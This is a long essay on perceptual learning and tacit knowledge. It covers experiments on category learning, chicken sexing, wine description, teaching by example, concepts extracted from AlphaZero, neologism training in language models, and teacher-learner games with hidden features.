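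Among the people who eventually did well, the first group learned the rule more accurately than the second. This doesn't by itself show that people had absorbed which parts go together just from looking, because those who had seen random combinations did as well as the first group. The second group also did no worse than people who had seen only fish. Folstein and colleagues conclude that seeing the parts helped everyone, but that the wrong pairings cancelled out this benefit for the second group.

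The effect also appeared only in the better half of the participants. The other half were still near chance at the end, regardless of what they had seen beforehand. The main comparisons therefore involve about sixteen people in each group. The experiment is fair evidence that people pick up combinations without being told to, but it also shows that what they pick up may be wrong for the next task.

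### Whether people see differently

A sceptic could say that the participants see exactly what they saw before and have only learned what to say about it. *Category learning can alter perception and its neural correlates* describes one version of this objection. After training, people rate two things as less alike if they have different names, but the names may influence the rating without changing how the things look. The paper replies that this overlooks what it takes to attach the correct name in the first place. A learner who gives the right names must be responding to some difference, but this doesn't show that the difference has become more visible.

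The timing of brain responses gives better evidence. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) trained 96 people to sort drawings of fish into two kinds. Between one and four parts of the fish, such as the tail or the mouth, indicated the correct kind, depending on the difficulty. Before and after 200 attempts with feedback, each person rated how dissimilar pairs of fish were. About 40% learned to sort the fish, and after training they rated fish of the same kind as more alike and fish of different kinds as less alike. Their brains also responded differently between 80 and 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, which is early for a conscious decision about names. Those who failed to learn showed none of these changes, despite seeing as many fish and receiving as much feedback.

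An early response still doesn't settle the matter, because people who know that the tail matters can attend to it before the next fish appears. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science mentions another kind of evidence. Learning often fails to transfer to slightly different material, whereas someone who has acquired a general belief should be able to apply it anywhere.

Paul Sowden, Ian Davies and Penny Roling (2000) found a clear example with X-ray images. They told people with no medical training that abnormalities would show up as dots. With practice, participants detected fainter dots than they could at first, but they improved only on the kind they had practised on, either brighter or darker than the background. Everybody had the same instruction, and it applied equally well to both kinds of dot, so the improvement must have come from the images.

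### Burnston's argument against descriptions

In 2021, the philosopher Daniel Burnston drew on results like these to argue against diachronic cognitive permeation, the view that a person's beliefs can shape how their perception changes as they learn. Suppose you have never seen a pine tree, and someone hires you to cut down all the pines in a mixed grove. They point out which trees are pines, and after a few weeks you spot them at a glance. Susanna Siegel, who came up with this example, argues that the pines now look different because your perception has come to represent the property of being a pine tree. She suggests, as one possible explanation, that your beliefs about the leaves and structure of pines caused the change.

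Dustin Stokes and Vincent Bergeron point out that evolution may have prepared us to recognise faces but cannot have prepared us to recognise the Pink Panther or the Coca-Cola logo. If perception cannot represent such things on its own, our knowledge of them may help it do so. Stokes also suggests that people learn to recognise Mondrian's paintings because they form beliefs about how the paintings are organised.

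Burnston sets two conditions for a belief to play this part. The priority condition is that the learner must have the belief before the learning takes place. The specificity condition is that the belief must be detailed enough to settle what the learner comes to perceive. Someone might need to know that a rare bird nests only on mountaintops in order to find the chicks and learn what they look like. This belief meets the first condition but not the second, because it would have been just as useful whatever the chicks looked like. Burnston calls such a belief a causal precursor, and he says the same of labels. If somebody hands you a strange object and tells you it is a "glunk", you know that this object is a glunk but nothing about what glunks look like in general.

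Descriptions are more promising, since they do say what things look like. His argument against them runs as follows:

1. If the permeation view is true, learners have descriptive beliefs beforehand that make the learning possible and that specify what they come to perceive.
2. To make learning possible, a description has to name features the learner can already perceive.
3. Perceptual learning gives the learner new perceptual content, meaning that perception comes to represent something new.
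4. New content differs from anything the learner could already perceive.
5. So the content of the helpful beliefs differs from the content the learner acquires. (From 2 and 4)
6. So beliefs that specify the new content are not what makes the learning possible. (From 5)
7. So the permeation view is false. (From 1 and 6)

Goldstone's squares illustrate the second premise. Telling novices that the A squares are more saturated doesn't help if they cannot separate saturation from brightness, because they don't know what to look for. Telling them that the A squares are brighter or larger would help, but they can already see brightness and size. Training gives them a finer sensitivity to these features, which a description like "the bright ones are A" does not capture.

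Burnston also thinks people don't have beliefs as detailed as the permeation view requires. The children's cartoons *David the Gnome* and *The Littl' Bits* both feature small people with pointed hats, big cheeks and small noses. Regular viewers tell them apart easily, as Burnston did when he was four, though nobody had given him a list of differences. He mentions that only the Littl' Bits have red dots on their cheeks. Knowing this would let a newcomer sort pictures of the two, but regular viewers also respond to the shape and spacing of the features.

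The psychologists Lee Brooks and Samuel Hannah taught people to recognise cartoon creatures from a description, then tested them on new creatures that all fitted it equally well. People did better with those that looked more like the creatures they had practised on, so they had learned more than the description contained.

### Where the argument is open to question

The second premise is plausible for single features, but descriptions usually combine several. "A furry head with a square body, or a bald head with a round one" refers only to parts that anybody can see, yet it gives the exact rule for a group that no participant had met before. Hume's man who has never seen a particular shade of blue could learn where it lies among the other shades from a description based only on those he has seen. So a description made up of familiar features can specify something new, and in such cases step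 5 doesn't follow from steps 2 and 4.

Burnston could answer that the rule specifies which humanoids are Mogs without specifying how a practised observer sees them. Someone who knows the rule has to check the head and then the body, while someone with enough practice might see the combination at once. But if "content" means how the observer's perception encodes the thing, hardly any description could specify it, because a description of a humanoid doesn't specify how anyone's visual system should represent that humanoid. Siegel and Stokes need not claim otherwise. On this reading the argument succeeds, but it refutes a claim that few people would make.

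His dimensions of faces support his argument better than the humanoids do. They depend on many small relations between features, and neither the participants nor the experimenters had a short description of them, so the limit on descriptions seems real here.

The step from 5 to 6 assumes that a belief must specify the whole of what the learner acquires. Burnston considers counting beliefs that specify only part of it, but fears that almost any belief would then qualify. For example, if you know that ostriches cannot fly, you will look for them on the ground, which slightly affects how you learn to recognise them. He sees no principled way to distinguish this belief from a description of their feathers.

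One way to test whether a belief does more than lead the learner to the examples is to keep the examples the same and change only what the learner hears. Whether you hear that the glunks are on the left or in the cupboard makes no difference to what you learn, provided you end up looking at the same glunks. But if one person is told to look at the fins of a set of fish and another is told to look at the tails, they may well come to see the same fish differently. If they do, what they heard has affected what they learned from the examples, even if it left out most of what they eventually perceived.

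Chess might be a real case. Experienced players see groups of pieces as units, and Jenkin attributes this partly to their knowledge of the rules and of strategy. Someone who had looked at the same boards without knowing how the pieces move would probably not see the same groups. Jenkin leaves open whether the players' perception is a rational response to what they know or just an effect of it.

Connolly, in *Perceptual Learning and the Contents of Perception*, offers a more modest explanation of the pine tree example. He thinks learners come to attend to the features that distinguish pines, such as the colour or thickness of the bark, and that this shift of attention makes the pines look different. He also notes that in Siegel's story somebody points out the pines and then leaves the learner alone with them. So the best-known example of this kind of learning involves pointing and weeks of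 practice, but no description.

### What labels and feedback contribute

Burnston is right that a single label doesn't describe appearance, but a whole set of labels can show which items belong together. In Goldstone's experiment with brightness and saturation, everyone in training saw the same sixteen squares, and only the labels differed between groups of learners. There are 6,435 ways to divide sixteen squares into two equal sets, and the labels specify one of them. Whoever supplies the labels need not know what the two sets look like. A learner who can respond to the relevant difference, however poorly at first, can then work out what the squares in each set have in common. In the X-ray experiment, the instruction stayed the same while the images differed. Together, the experiments show that what people come to perceive depends on both the signals they receive and the examples they see.

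Connolly takes his account of how this happens from Goldstone, David Landy and Lionel Brunel, who compare it to a baby flailing its arms. The baby moves at random and repeats the movements that bring its hand where it wants. Likewise, someone learning to recognise wrens attends to the birds in various ways. If attending to the plumage helps to pick out the wrens, that habit becomes stronger, and habits that don't help fade. The learner need not notice any of this. For it to work, the describer only has to give more favourable verdicts when the learner attends in more useful ways.

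Labels may also help even when they add no information. Gary Lupyan, David Rakison and James McClelland (2007) had people learn which aliens to approach and which to avoid. After each choice, participants found out whether they were right, and some then also received a nonsense name for that kind of alien. There were only two kinds, so the feedback had already given the answer, but the people who received names learned faster. In a second experiment, participants instead learned non-verbally where each kind lived, and this did not help. A name seems to make it easier to treat a group of things as belonging together.

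People can get better at perceiving a difference even when feedback doesn't show them which of their answers were wrong. Michael Herzog and Manfred Fahle (1997) studied a task in which people see two short lines, one above the other, and say whether the lower one is slightly to the left or to the right. People can detect offsets smaller than the spacing between receptors in the eye, and they improve with practice. Participants improved when they were told after every answer whether it was right, and also when they were told only what percentage they had got right in a whole block of trials. They did not improve when the feedback was random.

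Random feedback can be worse than none, since people can improve at this task without feedback. A likely explanation is that the participants could already see the larger offsets and so had some idea of when they were right. They could use this to teach themselves, and an overall score would show them whether they were improving. Feedback that kept contradicting what they saw would disrupt this learning. If this is correct, vague feedback should work less well for a learner who can't perceive the difference at all, such as someone who hears /r/ and /l/ as the same sound.

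Kazuhisa Shibata, Takeo Watanabe and colleagues (2011) produced perceptual learning without showing people any patterns during training. They first recorded activity in the early visual areas of the brain while people looked at stripes in three orientations, and trained a program to recognise the activity that went with each. Over several days, the participants then lay in the scanner and tried to make a disc on a screen as large as possible by somehow changing their brain activity. The program made the disc larger the more closely their activity resembled the response to one of the three orientations. A larger disc earned them more money, but they did not know what it measured. Afterwards they were better at recognising that orientation in a noisy picture, but not the other two.

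The score depended on the participants' brain activity and not on anything they saw, so they could not have learned by comparing examples. They could not have learned from a description either, because nobody had told them that the training had anything to do with stripes. However, the program could only reward patterns of activity that it had already recorded from the same person looking at real stripes, so the training strengthened a response their brains could already produce.

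## Perceiving a difference without being able to put it into words

Someone who has learned to perceive a difference through practice may find it hard to pass on. The people who learned to sort blended faces, for example, could say little more than that one group looked happier. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that we can know more than we can tell. His first example was that we can recognise one face among a million but usually can't say how.

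Polanyi explained this by saying that we attend from some things to others. When we recognise a friend, we rely on the shape of the nose and the distance between the eyes, but we attend to the whole face. Someone feeling their way in the dark with a stick notices the kerb, not the pressure of the stick against their palm. They could say little about the pressure if asked, even though they could not have found the kerb without it.

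Polanyi also noted that the police had begun to keep large collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features, from which a witness could put together a good likeness. He accepted that the witness had then communicated much of what they knew. But the witness had known the face before seeing the pictures, and could not have told anyone then what it looked like. Knowledge can therefore be tacit for one person at one time and still be possible to express.

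A describer may be unable to put a difference into words because there are too few words for what they perceive, or because they don't know what they are responding to. Philosophers have mostly discussed the first problem, using shades of colour as examples.

### More shades than words

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans asked whether we have as many colour concepts as there are shades we can tell apart. He thought not, and philosophers have developed his question into the fineness-of-grain argument. We can tell apart far more shades than we have concepts for. If what we perceive consisted entirely of concepts, we would need one for every shade. So some of what we perceive is not conceptual.

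Paint manufacturers get round the shortage of colour names by inventing more, but Diana Raffman pointed out in the 1990s that this only helps if people can remember which shade each name goes with. Most people can tell two similar reds apart when they see them together, but if they later see only one, they often cannot say which it is. Halsey and Chapanis (1951) found that observers could reliably identify only about a dozen hues of the spectrum seen one at a time, though people can distinguish well over a hundred side by side. Raffman made the same point about music. A listener can hear that one note is very slightly sharper than another without being able to recognise either the next day.

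John McDowell replied to Evans in *Mind and World* (1994) that someone looking at a shade can think of it as "that shade". This concept is exactly as fine-grained as their perception, because the sample in front of them settles which shade they mean. McDowell required the concept to outlast the experience, though perhaps only briefly, since otherwise the person could not use it in later thought. Sean Kelly objected that people can tell apart shades they could not pick out again a moment later. By McDowell's requirement, they would lack a concept of "that shade" while plainly seeing it.

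McDowell may well be right that "that shade" is a concept, but over the telephone the phrase doesn't tell the listener which shade the describer means. The describer could post a scrap of the fabric, which the listener could hold against other things without relying on anyone's memory. If they both own the same colour chart, the describer could give a number from it instead. Either way, the listener learns the shade from a sample, and the words only indicate which sample. To pick the number, the describer has to see that the fabric matches 5 and not 6, which they can do without a name for the colour.

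### Ineffability as lost information

Ji, Elmoznino and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Richness and Ineffability for Phenomenally Conscious States*, propose a way to measure how much of an experience words leave out. They equate the richness of a state with its entropy, H(X), which is the average number of yes-or-no questions it takes to find out which of its possible values the state has. Its ineffability is the uncertainty that remains when someone has heard the words, Y:

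H(X|Y) = H(X) − I(X;Y)

Here I(X;Y) is the information that the words carry about the state. Suppose a customer has in mind one of 1,024 equally likely shades of paint, so identifying the shade takes 10 bits. There are eight colour words, each covering 128 shades. When the customer says "red", the assistant gains 3 bits and still lacks 7, so a guess has one chance in 128 of being right. If they both know that the customer is choosing from the four reds in this month's sale, only 2 bits are missing. The word "red" still covers 128 shades, but knowing about the sale gives the assistant 5 of the 7 bits that the word left out.

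Ji and colleagues think much of the information is lost before anyone speaks. They treat the brain as a system whose activity tends to settle into a limited number of stable patterns, called attractors. Many starting points lead to the same attractor, as a marble dropped anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom. The attractors are separate from one another, so a word can name one, but the name doesn't preserve how the activity got there.

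In a study of the auditory cortex in mice, each local group of neurons jumped between at most three distinct patterns. A program given only each group's pattern identified the sound the mouse had heard with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 87.3% when it was given the full record of activity. The patterns leave out a lot of detail, but hardly any of the information the program needed to identify the sound.

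More information is lost when one person communicates an experience to another. Entropy is a poor measure of this loss. In an example from Ji and colleagues, Bob almost always thinks of Beethoven when Alice talks about tennis. Anyone who knew Bob's thought could work out Alice's, so the conditional entropy is low, yet Bob has not understood her. Ji and colleagues instead use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. The ineffability of Alice's experience to Bob is then the length of the shortest program that would turn Bob's state into hers. They prove a result linking this length to how differently the two brains work, with a greater difference making the experience harder to communicate.

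*Wanting to Be Understood Explains the Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (2025) reports that the optic nerve carries tens of megabits a second, while people can consciously report a few hundred bits a second at most. But a describer rarely has to convey everything they see. The sex of a day-old chick, for example, is one bit, which the word "male" or "female" fully conveys. To teach someone else to tell the sexes apart, an expert has to convey a rule for working out a chick's sex from its appearance. That rule might be long or short, and the amount of detail in the expert's experience doesn't tell us which.

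### The chicken sexers

Egg hatcheries want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the comb and other obvious signs of sex appear only after a month. Professional sexers therefore open the chick's vent and look at a bump inside called the bead, which is about the size of a pinhead. They sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy. *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002) reports that in many cases they claim to have no idea how they decide. One sexer told Horsey that a colleague had said of a chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel" (quoted in *Thank God It's Sexy Friday*, The Last Word on Nothing).

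Biederman and Shiffrar (1987), in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, looked for a rule that distinguishes male chicks from female ones. Biederman had studied a published set of 18 photographs on and off for almost two decades without seeing how the males differed. He and Shiffrar watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the important part of each photograph. Once they knew where to look, they noticed that the bead was convex in males and flat or concave in females. They drew the two shapes for Carlson, who agreed that this was the difference.

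They then wrote a one-page instruction that took about a minute to read. Readers had to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above them. Male swellings look round, like a ball or a watermelon, while female ones look flat or come to a point like an upside-down pine tree. Novices who read this improved from 60.5% to 84% correct on the 18 photographs. Novices who took the test twice without the instruction went from 59% to 54%.

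Five professionals averaged only 72% on the same photographs. The photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types, so they weren't typical of a day's work. When Biederman and Shiffrar weighted each picture by how common its type is, the expected scores were 84.1% for the professionals and 89.8% for the instructed novices. They suspect that using photographs also put the professionals at a disadvantage, because with a live chick they can vary their finger pressure and watch the bead change shape.

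The instruction closed the gap on a paper test, but the novices never sexed live chicks. One hatchery in the 1960s paid sexers a cent for each correct bird and charged them 35 cents for each mistake. At 89.8% accuracy, a sexer would have lost an average of about 2.7 cents per chick. The professionals told Biederman and Shiffrar that they had reached 95% accuracy within two to four months and their best performance, above 99%, in two to six years. They spent much of that time learning unusual types, for which the simple rule is less help, and they also had to learn to handle the birds.

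Another weakness of the experiment is that Biederman and Shiffrar found the rule by studying the same 18 photographs they used to test people. New photographs would have been a fairer test. Still, after the instruction, the novices tended to make mistakes on the same pictures as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores across the pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82, which suggests that the novices were now using a feature that the professionals also use.

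The sexers learned the job by sorting live birds while an expert checked the results. A few already described males as "round" and females as "pointy", but none of the sexers remembered seeing a diagram like the one in the instruction. Carlson could point to the right place, and two outsiders could then compare the places he had circled and describe the difference. A good interviewer may therefore be able to get a description from a describer who can only point. It worked here because the rule was short, and an interviewer might not have found such a simple rule for the blended faces.

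### Matching wines to descriptions

Wine drinkers have the opposite trouble. They produce plenty of descriptions, but it is unclear how much these convey. The linguist Adrienne Lehrer tested this and reported the results in *Wine and Conversation* (1983). One person described a wine to another, who tasted several wines and tried to pick it out. The listeners did little better than guessing.

Gregg Solomon (1990) found that experts could match wines to other experts' descriptions better than chance, but novices could not. Richard Gawel (1997) compared two groups of experienced tasters and found that those with formal training did better at the task than those without. This suggests that a speaker and a listener need to have learned to use the words in the same way, in addition to having experience drinking wine.

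A listener may choose the wrong wine because the speaker chose the wrong words, because the two have different ideas of what "earthy" means, or because the listener cannot taste the difference. Having the speakers match their own descriptions to the wines a week later can help narrow down the cause. If they can't do it either, the descriptions probably left out what distinguished the wines.

In the 1980s, Ann Noble and her colleagues at the University of California, Davis, paired a list of wine aroma terms with recipes for samples, such as a piece of bell pepper soaked in a plain wine. People in different places could then learn the same word from the same smell. As with the colour chart, the descriptions become more useful once both parties have the samples. But this works only for qualities that somebody has isolated in a recipe.

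### Choosing the right examples

Computer scientists study how a describer without words should choose examples. They use the idea of a teaching set, which is the smallest set of labelled examples that leaves the learner with only the target concept. Searcy and Shafto (2014), in *Learning biases for teaching boolean concepts*, illustrate it with an invented category, "feps". Objects may or may not be red and may or may not be square, which gives four kinds of object. Suppose the learner is considering only three hypotheses:

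| Hypothesis | Red and square | Red, not square | Square, not red | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feps are red | fep | fep | no | no |
| Feps are not square | no | fep | no | fep |
| Feps are neither red nor square | no | no | no | fep |

A teacher can convey that feps are red with one example, a red square called a fep, because a red square isn't a fep under the other two hypotheses. To convey that feps are not square, the teacher needs two examples. A red circle called a fep rules out the third hypothesis, and a blue circle called a fep rules out the first.

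Teaching here depends mostly on which concepts the learner has already excluded. The four kinds of object allow 2⁴, or 16, possible concepts, since each kind may or may not be a fep. Searcy and Shafto prove that a learner who gives every possible concept equal weight needs to see every kind of object. If the teacher leaves one out, two concepts will always fit everything the learner has seen and differ only on the missing kind. With ten yes-or-no features there are 1,024 kinds of object, and the learner would need an example of each, so teaching would have no advantage over labelling everything.

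The target also has to be among the learner's hypotheses. Suppose feps are things that are red or square, but the learner is still considering only the three hypotheses in the table. The teacher shows a red square and calls it a fep, and the learner concludes that feps are red. If the teacher then shows a blue square and calls that a fep too, the learner has no hypothesis left. Further examples can reveal that something is wrong, but they can't lead this learner to the right concept. Fodor made a similar argument, that a learner can only test hypotheses it can form. A description could supply the missing combination, and perceptual learning might supply a feature that the learner couldn't previously separate from others.

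Teachers also have to guess which concepts the learner is considering. Searcy and Shafto show that if teacher and learner each consider only a small fraction of the possible concepts, and the teacher cannot predict which ones the learner considers, the chance that a minimal set of examples will work falls towards zero as the number of features grows. The teacher will leave out an example that seemed unnecessary but that the learner needed.

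They suggest that teachers get around this by leaving out features. If someone says "a red square is a fep" without mentioning its size, a cooperative learner can infer that size doesn't matter. This is harder to do by pointing, because a real red square always has some size. Drawings can also leave features out, as the sketches in the chick-sexing instruction did by showing the shape of the bead and little else from the photographs. But whoever makes such a drawing has to know which features matter, and many chick sexers could not say which did. To make up for that, they would have to label far more examples than a teaching set contains.

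### Chess concepts without names

A computer program can also be a describer that makes a distinction it has no words for. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. Nobody labelled its ideas, and it cannot explain them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find some of these ideas and teach them to grandmasters.

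They assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the list of numbers by which the network represents a position. To find one, they compared positions from a line of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions from lines it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a direction v that meets this condition for each pair:

v · r(preferred) ≥ v · r(rejected)

Here r is the network's representation of a position. Many directions may satisfy the condition, so they favoured those that use as few of the numbers in r as possible.

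A direction found this way might be meaningless, or useless outside the positions it came from. To filter these out, Schut and colleagues collected positions that strongly exemplified each candidate and trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on the moves the full version chose there. They kept a candidate only if this training helped the weaker version on other positions involving the same concept, and helped more than training on random positions did. They also discarded candidates that human games could account for as well as AlphaZero's own games could.

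Four grandmasters then chose moves in positions that exemplified the concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for positions of this kind, without any name or explanation of the concept. Finally they tried new positions for the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. All four grandmasters improved, with their shares of correct moves rising from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%.

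These results are encouraging, but each player saw only a dozen or so positions at each stage, so the smallest improvement could reflect a single move. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero games, so the players may have learned something general, such as to look harder for quiet moves, instead of the particular concepts. The student network passed a better test, because it had to do better than it did with random positions. But the network was a version of the same program, and a person would bring different hypotheses to the same few examples, so what it could learn from them is only a rough guide to what a person could learn.

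Some other evidence suggests that strong chess programs use concepts that people lack. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers but only 50–65% from its deeper ones. They conclude that the deeper layers rely less on human concepts, but those concepts may still be there in a form that their method could not detect.

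### Inventing a word and asking what it means

People who often need to talk about something that has no name usually invent one. *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025) does the same with language models by adding a new word to the model's vocabulary. A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method learns the new word's embedding from examples.

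In their main experiments, they used Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small model from Google, and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the new word the embedding of an existing word that had nothing to do with the concept, such as "single".
2. They took 700 questions and added a request to each: "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap.
3. A stronger model wrote answers that showed the concept, such as answers that flatter the user. They paired these with the ordinary answers that Gemma would give.
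4. They trained the model to lower the loss, but changed only the new embedding and kept every other number fixed.

The loss falls when the flattering answer becomes more probable, either relative to the ordinary answer or relative to its own probability before training. No one ever tells the model that the word has to do with flattery.

Success was measured as the share of the gap between ordinary answers and the training examples that closed when the new word was used. For instance, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the examples for the single-sentence concept averaged 1.2. Using the new word in the request closed 98% of that gap. The average over seven concepts was 92%, and the lowest result was 36%, for long answers.

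They then asked the model what the word meant. For a word trained on wrong answers, it replied that such answers show "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". This is surprising, because the training included wrong answers but no description of them. The reply might also have been a lucky guess, so Hewitt and colleagues tested the descriptions by putting them into the request in place of the new word. An accurate description should produce the same kind of answer as the word. They asked a dozen questions about each word and had a stronger model summarise the replies into one long description. They also tried single-word synonyms that Gemma suggested.

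| Concept | Gap closed by the new word | By the long description | By the best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |

The long descriptions closed 83% of the gap on average. But the stronger model that wrote them had access to all of Gemma's replies, which contained the new word's effects as well as its meaning. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that for the "like" concept it may have detected how often Gemma used the word. The descriptions therefore came partly from an outside observer, as they did with the chick sexers.

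Some synonyms look wrong to people but work on models, and Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma, for example, gave "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence word. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request cut the median reply of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger model from the same company, from 37 sentences to 4. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* gives the example of a tiramisu recipe that is little more than a list of ingredients. Hewitt and colleagues see a possible connection with subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to a related one through data that look meaningless to people.

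Other synonyms probably reflect the meaning of the existing word whose embedding the new word started with. The word for frequent use of "like" started with the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". The word for short answers started with the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise". Gemma still used the new words correctly, so a model, like a person, can use a word correctly without being able to explain it.

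Most of these concepts already had names, which made it possible to check the results, but one experiment used a concept that is much harder to name. Hewitt and colleagues sampled many answers from Gemini and kept those that were clearly more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. A program can compute this difference, but nobody has a short description of what the more probable answers have in common. When the request came with five examples, Gemma produced such an answer 28% of the time. With a trained word, it did so 67% of the time. It may have learned partly to keep answers short, since 63% of these answers were also short.

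Hewitt acknowledges that nobody knows when a model will be able to explain what it has learned, and that it may be less able to do so when a concept is not closely tied to particular words. Because the rest of the model stays fixed, the new word can only call up behaviour that the model could already produce. If the model does not respond to a difference at all, no embedding will make it do so without changes to its other weights.

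## Teachers who lack the learner's perception

Chick sexers can see the difference they struggle to describe, unlike the colour-blind teacher with the tokens. An experiment that Sumers and colleagues published in 2020 comes close to that teacher's situation. The teachers knew what every object was worth, but some could not see the colours and shapes the learner had to use to recognise the valuable ones.

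### A game with hidden colours

Learners had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Each round had twenty objects in clusters of five, and learners had time to visit only one cluster. Circles earned points, squares lost them and triangles were worth nothing. Colour affected the amount, and the most valuable objects were pink circles for half of the players and yellow circles for the other half.

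The learner saw the colours and shapes but not the values. Between rounds, some teachers typed messages that the learner could not answer, while others replayed the round as the learner watched. In each group, some teachers saw both the learner's screen and the values, and the rest saw only the values. The scores below are averages over all ten rounds for 164 pairs and, for comparison, 111 people who played alone.

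| Teaching | What the teacher saw | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None; the player saw the values | – | 168 |
| Demonstration | Values only | 105 |
| Messages | Values, colours and shapes | 100 |
| Demonstration | Values, colours and shapes | 98 |
| Messages | Values only | 59 |
| None; the player saw colours and shapes | – | 59 |

Players without a teacher reached 59 by learning a little from their own scores. Messages from a teacher who could not see the colours did not raise the average score. A demonstration from a teacher who also could not see them closed about 42% of the gap between no teaching and seeing the values directly. Scores varied widely within each group, so the differences between 98, 100 and 105 are too small to mean much.

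The teachers' messages help to explain the result. Teachers who saw the colours mostly stated general rules, and about 24% of their words (excluding common words such as "the") named a colour or a shape, compared with about 2% for the other teachers. The other teachers wrote about positions and about what the learner had just done. A message such as "top left corner is the best" in effect labelled a single object. It was true of one round and helped in the next only if the learner remembered what had been in the corner and worked out what the good corners had in common.

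A demonstration also points at single objects, but while the learner is looking at them. Suppose the teacher's screen shows the value v(o) of each object o, and the learner's screen shows its colour and shape, f(o). The teacher steers towards objects with a high v(o), and the learner looks for a rule h such that h(f(o)) predicts which objects the teacher collects. The teacher doesn't need to know f or h. They only need to agree on where each object is, which they do because both screens have the same layout.

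Most of these teachers played for the highest score regardless of what they could see, so hiding the colours gave them no reason to change what they did. Sumers and colleagues suggest that a teacher who shows can act on what they know and leave the learner to infer why, while a teacher who tells has to infer what the learner is missing and find words that both of them can connect to the screen.

### What the learners took away

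Sumers and colleagues also estimated what each learner believed, using the objects they went for in the last three rounds. Their model gives a weight to each of 19 features: four colours, three shapes and the twelve combinations of a colour and a shape. An object's appeal, U, is the sum of the weights of its features, and the chance that a learner who has reached its cluster will collect it is

1 / (1 + e^(−U))

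For example, a learner might give circles a weight of 1 and pink circles an additional weight of 1. It would then collect a white circle about 73% of the time and a pink one about 88%.

Learners who watched demonstrations gave more weight to circles in general than those who read messages. But only learners whose teachers wrote messages and could see the colours gave about the right extra weight to the most valuable combination. Demonstrations hide such details, because a learner who sees a teacher collect three circles and score 18 cannot tell that two were worth 8 each and the third only 2. Messages also left out information, since many teachers named the best kind of circle immediately but mentioned only later, or never, that triangles were worthless.

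### Rules that combine features

In 2023, Sumers and colleagues published two further experiments with a simpler game and a more direct test of the learner's knowledge. The game had eight kinds of object, each pink or blue, square or triangular, and solid or hollow. A rule determined whether each kind was worth +1 or −1. Simple rules depended on one feature, so all pink objects might be good. Intermediate rules combined two, so solid pink objects and hollow blue ones might be good and the rest bad. After ten rounds, the learner said what each kind was worth.

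In the first experiment, with 416 participants, every teacher could see everything. Learners learned the rules better from messages than from demonstrations, and the advantage grew as the rules became more complex. Those who watched demonstrations tended to settle on a rule simpler than the real one.

In the second experiment, which had 568 participants, some teachers could not see the features. Learners picked up the simple rule in every condition, but those who got messages from teachers who could not see the features scored lower over the ten rounds than those who watched demonstrations. Most learners did well on the intermediate rule only if their teacher could both see the features and write about them. When the teacher could not see the features, messages had no advantage over demonstrations.

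Demonstrations had trouble with the intermediate rule because, as with the Mogs and Nibs, no single feature is enough to tell the two groups apart. The examples can also suggest a false rule by chance. If a teacher collects five good objects, and each is equally likely to be a square or a triangle, four or more will share a shape 37.5% of the time. The learner may then conclude that triangles are good. Participants' ratings fit this explanation. With the intermediate rule, those who gave demonstrations found the game easy, while those who watched them found it hard. When the teacher had to write without seeing the features, both found it hard.

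A teacher who sees only values could in principle convey more in writing than by playing. One teacher listed the value of every object in every round, but few people would go to that trouble. The failure of messages is therefore better evidence of what people manage in a short game than of a limit on language.

### How close these teachers come to the token teacher

The teachers in both studies had the right answers on their screens. Outside the laboratory, a describer may be wrong, and words can convey a mistake as accurately as a truth. In *The First Crank of the Cultural Ratchet* (Chopra, Tessler and Goodman, 2019), teachers worked out a rule from 50 labelled pictures of invented creatures, then explained it in a chat to a student who had seen none of the labels. Both then sorted 50 new creatures. The students were only 5.3 percentage points less accurate than the teachers on average,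 but they also copied their teachers' errors. A student's answers differed from their own teacher's on about 11 of the 50 creatures, and from those of other teachers of the same rule on 13.5.

The learners' perceptual task was also easy, because they could already tell pink from blue and knew the words for both. Someone who cannot yet separate brightness from saturation would probably need far more than ten rounds, and demonstrations would not show them what to attend to.

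The teachers also did not lack a sense. They had played a practice round with colours and shapes, so they knew what kind of thing the learner was looking at, even though they could not see which object was which. Replies from the learner might have been enough to make the written lessons work. If the learner could have typed "the one you liked was pink", the teacher could have kept a list, noticed that the pink circles had high values, and sent back a general rule about a colour that never appeared on the teacher's own screen.

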